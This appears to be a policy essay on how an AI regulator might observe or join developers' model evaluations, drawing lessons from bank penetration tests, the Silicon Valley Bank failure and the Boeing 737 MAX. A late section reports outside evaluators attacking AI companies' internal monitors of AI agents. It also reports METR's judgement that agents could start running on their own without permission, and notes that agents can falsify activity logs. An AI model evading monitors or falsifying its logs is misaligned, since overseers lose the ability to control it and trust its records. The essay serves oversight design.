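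Both systems take up a lot of officials' time. A CBEST assessment lasts 9 to 12 months on average. In the EU, preparation can take six months, the attack at least 12 weeks and the closing phase 18 weeks or more. That adds up to over a year, not counting the threat intelligence work. Each EU test also needs a second official who can stand in for the test manager.

### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Many of the weaknesses it describes were basic. Firms had left systems unpatched or inconsistently configured, stored passwords insecurely, and given some users more access than they needed. Some had poorly tuned monitoring, which made them slower to detect the testers. Staff fell for deceptive messages, and some help desks did little to check who was contacting them.

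The firms had also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and scored themselves above the targets in every area. These scores are consistent with the test results, since a firm can know a great deal about its attackers and still have weak passwords. But a regulator that saw only the scores would have judged the firms too favourably.

These problems are not new. The FCA drew attention to basic "cyber hygiene" when the regulators published an earlier edition of the findings. Firms may be repairing individual faults without dealing with their causes, which the Bank of England warns against, or different firms may just keep making the same mistakes. The 2025 findings don't include how many of the 13 firms had each weakness or how many had taken the test before, so they can't show whether repeated testing makes a firm safer. They also can't show what the regulators' participation added,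 because they don't compare these tests with similar ones that the firms ran alone.

The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between CBEST assessments, because new testers bring different methods. A regulator should change the people it places on a developer's evaluation team for the same reason, especially if they help choose the scope.

### What an AI regulator would gain from taking part

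In the example of the attack on a power utility, suppose the team plans to give the model only simple hacking tools. An observer can note this, and the regulator can give the result less weight, but by then the team may have spent three weeks on a test that shows very little. A participant can ask for better tools on the first day, which is a large advantage because there may be no time to repeat a weak evaluation before the release.

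A participant also learns things that people don't usually write down. Someone who has spent a week trying to get a model through a difficult task has a sense of whether it was close to succeeding, which is hard to get from a table of scores. In the CBEST bank tests, firms have to remove staff names, server names and other technical evidence from the test report before the regulator sees it, but an official who attended the weekly updates will at least have heard the testers explain where they got stuck and what help they needed.

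A regulator who joins the evaluation team may also get earlier warning of a problem. A bank undergoing a CBEST test must report serious concerns about the test to the regulator immediately. A regulator taking part in an AI evaluation could see a worrying result the day it appeared and ask the team to investigate before the release meeting.

Bank tests have another advantage. The defenders don't know they are being tested, so the official's involvement doesn't change how they behave. An AI evaluation team necessarily knows about its own tests, but the developer's security staff don't have to. With the help of a few insiders, a regulator could simulate an AI agent exceeding its permissions in an isolated system, then see whether the staff who monitor such agents notice and whom they tell. As in the bank tests, the insiders would need the power to stop the exercise, and the regulator could tell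 very few people about it.

### Why helping makes judging harder

Suppose the participant agrees to a set of 20 tasks and a danger threshold of 6. The model solves 4, and the company releases it. A month later, an outside expert shows that the tasks were far too hard for any model with the tools the team had provided. The company can correctly reply that the regulator's own expert approved the tasks. The participant must then admit her mistake or defend a bad test. Had she noticed the problem just before the release, she might have hesitated to raise it.

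TIBER-EU deals with part of this problem. The test manager is not accountable for how the control team runs the test, for its outcome or for the repairs, and the bank remains responsible for the risks. This helps if the testers accidentally shut down a payment system, but it helps less if the scope left out the bank's weakest system. The test manager approved that scope and, even without being accountable for the outcome, can't judge the decision impartially.

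Participation also prevents the regulator from learning how good the company's judgement is. If the regulator's expert points out that the software stopped the model too early on six tasks, the evaluation improves. But nobody will know whether the company would have noticed the problem itself, and the regulator needs to know that before it relies on evaluations its experts don't attend.

Bank regulators can tolerate the conflict more easily because neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU produces a pass or fail. The purpose is to find and fix weaknesses, and the bank stays open in the meantime. An official who approved a poor scope has wasted an opportunity but has not certified the bank as safe. An AI evaluation, however, usually leads to a decision about release. If the regulator can block that release, or if the public will take its silence as approval, the participating official's early decisions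 matter much more. An AI regulator that copied the bank tests without noticing this difference could end up approving a model based on a test it had partly written.

### Have governments joined AI developers' teams?

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have worked closely with developers, but mostly by running their own tests. In late 2024, under earlier names, both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. They called this joint testing because the two governments worked together. The developers supplied the models and received the findings.

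Their later work on safeguards was closer to participation, because the officials helped improve the products as well as measure them. OpenAI and Anthropic described this work in September 2025. The British institute repeatedly probed OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The American center found security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. Anthropic let both organizations test several versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests.

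Even so, these accounts describe government teams testing a developer's systems and reporting back to it, not officials working as members of the developer's own evaluation team. Neither institute appears to have announced such a placement, though an informal one may exist, since governments and developers don't publish all their arrangements. The outsiders known to have worked inside developers' safety operations in 2026 came from private organisations.

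The institutes' work on safeguards already involves a mild form of the conflict. If the British institute advises OpenAI on a filter and later tests it, the institute is partly testing its own advice and may overlook a weakness it missed the first time. This does limited harm while the institute has no power to approve or block a model. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the same kind of help would come from a government that could also block the release.

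### Separate people for taking part and for judging

The European and British frameworks differ on whether a bank's supervisors should join the team that oversees its test. TIBER-EU strongly encourages authorities to keep them out, to protect the effectiveness of the test and what the bank learns from it. Presumably a bank will discuss its weaknesses more openly with an official who won't be assessing it. CBEST teams include both supervisors and cyber specialists, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, and the regulator uses the results to form its own view of the bank's security.

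Under the British approach, a supervisor who has followed the test for months understands why each repair matters and is harder to mislead about whether the bank has finished it. When one team hands over to another, some of that knowledge is lost. There seems to be no published comparison of the two approaches, so the choice depends on what the regulator will use the test for. A mixed team makes sense if the main aim is to help the company improve, but the European division is safer if the regulator must decide whether to accept the result.

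Even the European division of roles is incomplete. The ECB's test manager consults the bank's supervisors about the scope, so the supervisors may also feel committed to it. Under the general TIBER-EU framework, the test manager who leads the test and approved its plan also signs the attestation. In the ECB's version, the ECB issues the attestation as an authority, but the cyber team that oversees the tests organises the attestation.

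An AI regulator should separate the staff who join a developer's evaluation team from those who judge the evaluation. A participant can help choose the risks, design the tasks and suggest ways to draw out the model's abilities. Someone who had no part in the design should grade the results, sign the regulator's assessment of the evaluation and decide whether to lift the hold on the model's release. This reviewer should also write down what a good test would look like before talking to the participant.

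The participant should keep a dated record of what she proposed, what the company rejected and what still worried her when the tests began. The judge can then question her about the evaluation, as he questions the company's employees. The regulator should also state in writing at the start, as on the release form for a hold point, that her agreement to a plan does not commit the regulator to accepting the result.

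Joining the team takes at least two qualified people for each evaluation, one to join and one to judge the result, which is difficult when there are so few. If a regulator has two cyber specialists, each could join one developer's team and judge the other developer's evaluation. But each would be judging work the other had helped design, so they might go easy on each other. Three specialists could avoid this by working in a circle. Ann joins developer A's team and Ben judges the result, Ben joins B's team and Carla judges, and Carla joins C's team and Ann judges. All of them would need to maintain strict confidentiality, since each would see inside two competing companies.

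A regulator with only one specialist should have her observe the evaluations, not help design them. The developer can hire other experts to improve its tests, but the regulator would have nobody else to judge those tests.

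## Reporting what observers see and acting on it

The notes a regulator's expert takes while watching an evaluation or working on the evaluation team protect people only if someone with power over the company acts on them. In two of the best-documented regulatory failures of recent years, at Silicon Valley Bank and at Boeing, people inside the regulator already knew about much of what went wrong.

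### From a note to an order

Suppose the observer of the power-utility evaluation sees a team member stop four runs that are going badly, and the company's report later counts only the completed runs. Her note should record the time, the run numbers and what the team member said, separately from her opinion of his motives.

The note becomes a finding when the regulator decides that the company has not met a stated requirement, such as a promise in its test plan to report every run. Someone should first check the facts with the company, since the four runs may have crashed. The regulator then decides how serious the finding is. If the model was close to succeeding in one of the missing runs, the result the release depends on may be wrong. If all four stopped in the first minute, the fault is probably poor record-keeping.

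Next, the regulator sets a deadline. "Report the four runs and have a second team grade them before the release meeting" is much harder to put off than "Improve the reporting of runs," which can stay open for years because nobody can say when the company has done it. If the company misses the deadline or disputes the finding, more senior people on both sides take up the matter, and the regulator may eventually order the company to stop.

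The NRC and the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank and one of the country's main bank supervisors, both have a version of this sequence.

| Step | NRC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A shortfall that is more than minor | A "matter requiring attention" or a "matter requiring immediate attention" |
| Severity | A colour, from green to red | The type of finding, and the bank's ratings |
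| Correction | The plant logs the fault, and inspectors check the repair | The bank fixes the problem, and supervisors close the finding |
| Escalation | Extra inspections | Lower ratings, then a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank agrees to specific repairs |
| Order | Can shut down a reactor | Can issue a formal enforcement order |

Some observations are too urgent to go through all these steps first. If a test machine turns out not to be isolated, the observer needs to be able to phone someone who can stop the test within the hour. The regulator can settle the wording of the finding afterwards.

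### Public reports and confidential ones

The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds details about security. Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential, and US rules generally forbid the bank to disclose them. The Federal Reserve released its supervisory records on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank had ceased to exist, and the *Preface* (2023) to its review explains that the agency did so because the events were exceptional.

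Secrecy has a particular justification in banking, because a bank can fail when enough depositors hear that it is in trouble. If the Federal Reserve had announced in 2022 that Silicon Valley Bank managed its cash badly, the announcement might have started the run, or it might have forced the bank to raise money while its losses were still small.

Confidentiality may also make managers more candid with examiners, because their words won't appear in a newspaper. But it did not make Silicon Valley Bank's managers candid even with their own board. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review says that their updates to the directors did not properly highlight the bank's cash problems until November 2022.

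Public reports let outsiders check the regulator as well as the company. The Union of Concerned Scientists could argue against self-assessment at nuclear plants because the NRC's inspection reports were public. Nobody outside the Federal Reserve could have made a similar case about Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. But a company has more reason to fight over each sentence of a public report, and an inspector has more reason to leave out a suspicion she can't yet prove.

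AI companies have no depositors, so the strongest argument for secrecy in banking mostly doesn't apply to them. The better arguments are that a report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers a gap in a company's defences. These risks justify removing or delaying some details, but not hiding the whole finding.

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure for private evaluators working inside AI companies: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. A bare statement may do harm, because readers may take the company's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. A summary gives the conclusions without enough evidence to judge them, and the company may press to leave out a near miss, arguing that nobody was hurt. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, followed by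 the company's account of which recommendations it will adopt.

The company would have a narrow right to redact specified information before publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limiting this right to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else. The company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the company block publication of the findings entirely. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to invite evaluators in, but a regulator with a legal right of entry does not need to offer it.

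A regulator could publish each finding with its severity, its deadline and whether the company met it, while keeping the observer's notes of conversations confidential. Employees could then speak freely, and the public could still see whether the company acted on the findings. If a finding describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, the regulator could delay publication until the company has fixed it, up to a time limit. Once the limit passes, the regulator should publish the finding without the technical details. Without a limit, a company could keep an embarrassing finding secret by never fixing the problem.

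### Who can make an AI company act

Publicity can embarrass a company but can't compel it to act. Charnock and colleagues consider three places an evaluator inside an AI company could take a serious concern. The first is a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The next level up is the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The last resort is a government body.

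| Who receives the concern | What they can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senior safety employee | Work by the staff under his authority, and whatever else the company lets him decide | Has reasons to play down bad news, and can't overrule the chief executive |
| Board or oversight body | A board can instruct managers and replace them; a committee or trust has only the powers the company's rules give it | Depends on its independence and on what managers tell it |
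| Government body | Whatever the law allows | May lack the legal power or the staff |

Governments differ greatly in their power to act on an evaluator's report. The European Commission can fine a developer or, in urgent cases, keep its model off the market. Unless the draft SAFE AI Act passes, the US government could be well informed by such a report but have little power to order a response.

Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating concerns one level at a time, and to government only in exceptional cases, such as a possible violation of the law or an imminent threat to safety. In those cases, the evaluator would write a largely unredacted report for officials. Escalating in steps gives the company a fair chance to correct itself, but it requires a clear threshold for moving up, which they leave for others to work out. They also want individual evaluators to keep the right to report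 serious dangers to the authorities if the agreed route fails.

An observer employed by a regulator already works for the government, so her regulator has to decide how high in the company to raise each concern. It can leave a missing log entry to the team leader. A result that should delay a release ought to go straight to the board, in the regulator's own words, so that managers can't soften it. Even this may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank's directors heard about the bank's poor ratings directly from supervisors, but the Federal Reserve found that the board often treated such criticism as a compliance exercise.

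### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, more than 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

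On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the estimated cost to the national deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

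Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review by staff who had not supervised the bank. Michael Barr, then the agency's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the review. It found that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Basic faults in how the bank planned for a loss of deposits | Issued six findings, but later rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory |
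| Late 2021 | Signs of weak governance | Considered a lower rating and postponed it |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three findings that required immediate attention |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017, and planned a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | Issued the first formal finding on the subject |
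| December 2022 | Clients had taken out $49 billion during the year | Warned senior officials in an internal memo |
| March 2023 | The bank failed | The memorandum of understanding was still a draft |

The Federal Reserve traced the delay partly to the bank's earlier good ratings. A new, larger team took over in 2021, when the bank had grown big enough for stricter supervision. The team considered lowering the governance rating that autumn, but the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and officials decided they needed more evidence to justify a change.

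Too many people also had to agree. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had the authority to set the ratings, but in practice it sought the consent of staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, who also graded San Francisco's work. San Francisco, two groups of Board staff and the California regulator passed the memorandum of understanding back and forth for more than seven months, at one point delaying it to consider whether upcoming examinations would add anything. Meanwhile, the Board's staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team's ability.

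Barr's review also blamed a change of policy after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this. The review acknowledges that the effect of this pressure is hard to judge.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disagreed, arguing that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about processes rather than the risks that caused the bank to fail. The Federal Reserve's own list of the 31 findings partly supports him. About 15 concern computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only seven deal directly with liquidity or interest rates. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but had raised them only as advice. The inspector general likewise concluded that examiners should have looked much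 more closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's securities. Bolder supervisors with the same priorities might have spent 2022 pressing the bank to fix its processes instead of its interest-rate risk.

But the witness's explanation is incomplete. The six liquidity findings date from sixteen months before the failure, and the December memo named liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. The memo also described how the bank might have to sell its securities at a loss to pay depositors who were leaving, which is roughly what happened.

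In September 2026, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced the first results of a new review by an outside firm, Starling. The review concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's serious weaknesses by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It attributed the delay in acting to a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and to confusion over who had the authority to decide. Unlike Barr's review, it found that the 2018 policy changes had not caused the delay.

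The independence of both reviews can be questioned. Barr was judging the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles. Bowman had voted for some of those policies, and senators complained in a letter that Starling had close connections to Quarles (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The preliminary results are also less new than they sound. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes them as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The Federal Reserve did not release the full report with Bowman's announcement, so outsiders couldn't check its reasoning on the point in dispute. But both reviews agree that supervisors were too slow.

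The main failure in supervising Silicon Valley Bank was therefore acting too late, though supervisors also misjudged how serious the interest-rate problem was. They saw most of what mattered and reported it to their superiors. Earlier action might not have saved the bank, but it would have given the managers more time to raise money. The Federal Reserve notes that its inspector general had seen the same pattern in earlier failures of small banks, where many examiners found the main risks but acted too late to reverse the decline.

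Bowman says examiners can now raise concerns directly with senior supervisors in monthly reports. That would help if warnings weren't reaching senior officials, but the December 2022 memo did reach them. A deadline for the regulator to act would probably help more. Under the rules in 2022, the poor governance rating created a presumption that the Federal Reserve would take enforcement action, but it evidently had no deadline to finish.

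An AI regulator would have even less time. Seven months is nearly twice the roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a memorandum drafted at that speed could concern a model the company had already replaced. The regulator could give itself, say, two weeks to decide on a serious finding and keep the relevant hold point closed until it decides. The company would then have a reason to supply information quickly. To stop officials from deliberately delaying a company, the law could require them to justify any extension in writing.

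### Boeing and the employees who acted for the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner, but the law lets it authorise the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX by November 2016.

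The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move that part by up to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could activate it.

The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key FAA certification engineers didn't, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had not sent the engineers documents that explained it. FAA officials had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing how powerful it had become. The flight-test staff's knowledge didn't protect anyone because it didn't reach the colleagues who needed it.

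Information also failed to get from Boeing to the FAA. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test result, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

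In October 2018 a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after its MCAS software repeatedly forced the nose down, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had grounded theirs.

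Before the first crash, the main failure was in reporting, because people who knew about the software did not tell those who had to judge it. Boeing also judged badly when it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. After the first crash, the FAA had its own estimate of the danger, and the failure was in acting on it.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, made it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. These changes dealt with the failures in design approval, but the next accident started with a problem in the factory.

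In September 2023, workers at a Boeing plant opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, so that others could repair rivets. Nobody recorded the removal or put back the four bolts that held the panel in place. On 5 January 2024, the panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight soon after take-off. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also concluded that the FAA's inspections and audits had not ensured that Boeing fixed repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

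Here Boeing failed to see the missing bolts, largely because it had no record that would have prompted anyone to look. The FAA had seen individual lapses of the same kind but failed to judge them as a pattern and act on it. An observer of AI evaluations could easily make the FAA's mistake. One unreported run looks like carelessness, and a regulator that closes each such finding separately may never investigate why they keep occurring.

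After the accident, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks in an audit over the following weeks, the New York Times reported. The cap may have mattered more than the inspectors, because it cost Boeing money every month until the company could show improvement. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

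The FAA also found that pressure on the authorised employees had continued, although the law against interference had been in force for years. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. In one case, it said, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve an aircraft that the colleague thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

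That same month the FAA began to return some authority to Boeing. The company's employees and FAA inspectors would take turns, week by week, issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft. This is a sensible way to restore trust gradually, because the FAA can compare the faults that each group finds. If Boeing's employees find far fewer, the FAA will have a warning before it hands over more of the work.

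### What closer supervision changes

Failures like these can't show whether supervision works in general, because inquiries cover only the banks that failed. Regulators also normally send more examiners to riskier companies, which can make it look as if examiners cause trouble. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need to compare companies that received different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to their risk.

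*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) describes such a case among American savings institutions, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983 their federal regulator moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and the district's savings institutions, which had done nothing to cause the change, were examined far less often until the office hired and trained replacements.

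Institutions in the affected district took more risk than similar institutions elsewhere. They grew faster and moved into riskier property lending, and they later failed more often and at greater cost. The main reason for caution is that the district included Texas, where oil and property prices rose and then collapsed in the same decade, so any comparison with other regions has to separate the effect of missing examiners from that of the local economy. The loss of staff was also unusually large, so while the study is good evidence that removing most supervisors is dangerous, it provides little evidence about the value of adding one more.

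Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied the opposite case, in which some banks get extra attention. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and records of supervisors' hours show that the largest few banks in each get more time than their size and risk would explain. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be among the top five in one district and the twelfth largest in another. The researchers matched top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts.

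The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits, although companies often object that close supervision holds them back. But the researchers did not assign the attention at random. A bank that dominates its district may have other advantages, such as more loyal customers, that matching on size and risk doesn't fully account for.

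Although the two studies use different methods, periods and types of institution, both find that companies take less risk on average when supervisors pay them more attention. Silicon Valley Bank partly fits this pattern. Its scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing fast. Supervisors' hours rose steeply in 2022 but the bank still failed, so extra attention may come too late if a company has already taken on the risk.

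Both studies measure supervision as a whole, which includes examinations, private criticism, ratings and the threat of penalties. Neither covers officials watching a company run its own tests, and neither can separate the effect of supervisors' presence from that of their powers. A bank that lends more carefully when examiners visit may be responding to those powers. If so, an observer at an AI company who lacked them would have much less effect.

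## How the first assessments inside AI companies measure up

In 2026 two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access that no AI regulator is known to have had, but with none of a bank supervisor's powers. Between them they completed four assessments from March to November, and METR also placed six people at Anthropic for a longer stay. The evaluators attacked systems, read logs and analysed data. There is little sign that they watched a company test its own model, so most of this work was not observation in the strict sense. But it provides evidence of how AI companies treat outsiders who work on site and ask awkward questions, which the record of nuclear plants and banks can't provide.

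### Attacking the monitoring systems

AI developers use AI agents for much of their research and engineering, and run monitoring systems to catch agents that misbehave. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of these monitoring systems at Anthropic and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems.

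METR and Redwood later each sent one employee to OpenAI for three weeks to attack its monitoring. METR reported on 22 October that the two had also found several new weaknesses.

Three person-weeks of work at one company and six at the other were enough to find faults that the companies' own staff had missed. That is a good result for so little work, but it doesn't show how many faults remain. The tester at Anthropic covered only part of the monitoring, and three weeks is too short to learn whether a repair still works after the company changes its systems.

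METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on an embedded exercise of this kind to consider whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start. It could study the means by testing models from outside, but to judge the opportunity it had to know how well the companies' safeguards worked.

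### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face began after the harm was done. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

If the investigators had kept to the two days they first planned, they would have written their report from a less complete record. The gaps do not necessarily mean that OpenAI was hiding anything, since its systems had lost some records of the agents' activity. But the investigators had to read enough of the first set to notice that something was missing, and then be willing to ask again. Because agents can also falsify the record, METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most critical security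 systems. A regulator that plans to rely on logs should insist on this protection.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report before publication. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, they had left out nothing that mattered to what they concluded. Both organisations still endorsed the findings and spoke well of the access they had received by the end. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

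The evaluators deserve credit for admitting that the risk of displeasing OpenAI affected their text even where OpenAI had not asked for a redaction. Their admission is also the best evidence so far of what happens when evaluators depend on an invitation.

### Measuring the speed of Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If AI systems greatly accelerate work on their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and gave METR its forecasts for future models, along with data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

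METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express.

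METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and again stressed how uncertain the figure was. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI use accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. METR was more confident in ruling out that the acceleration came from Anthropic starting to expand its computing power faster. People still direct the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

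METR gave several good reasons to treat the estimate with caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees put their own speedup from the newest model at up to 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight because employees had answered with little effort and because a company doesn't speed up by as much as its individual employees do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

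Inside access affected METR's result. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that the public had not seen. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with data only on public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

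METR published a second report on the same day, about the risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. After reading the public version, a private version and other nonpublic data, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Of all the work in 2026, this came closest to testing the company's judgement against an outsider's, because METR had much of the same evidence as Anthropic and reached its own view. However, METR had probably seen Anthropic's conclusions first, so this was not a parallel assessment.

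### What the redactions cost

In the speed assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its results depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's results did depend significantly on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

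*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, includes METR's own account of the redactions in German. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important.

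Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat published, he said the details of what was driving the speedup were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

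The second reason is serious, since a safety report that helped rivals speed up would do harm. But it only justifies withholding the evidence from the public. Anthropic could let another evaluator read the same material under the same duty of confidentiality and say whether they agreed with METR. A second reading would be particularly useful because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

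The redactions affect METR's forecast most. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident in this conclusion. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Readers therefore have hardly any means of judging METR's tentative answer to perhaps the most important question in the report.

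The publication of the headline estimate also does not prove that Anthropic would tolerate a damaging one. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast. The criticism of its public risk report is better evidence of tolerance, because Anthropic had little to gain from it.

### Six METR employees at Anthropic

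On 15 October Anthropic announced a longer arrangement, which McCandlish describes as separate from the speed assessment. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

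The six evaluators don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

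Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

These terms are much better for METR than those of the speed assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't public, but how much better depends on the categories. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. If the categories cover those details, Anthropic could probably have made many of the same redactions to the speed report under the new terms.

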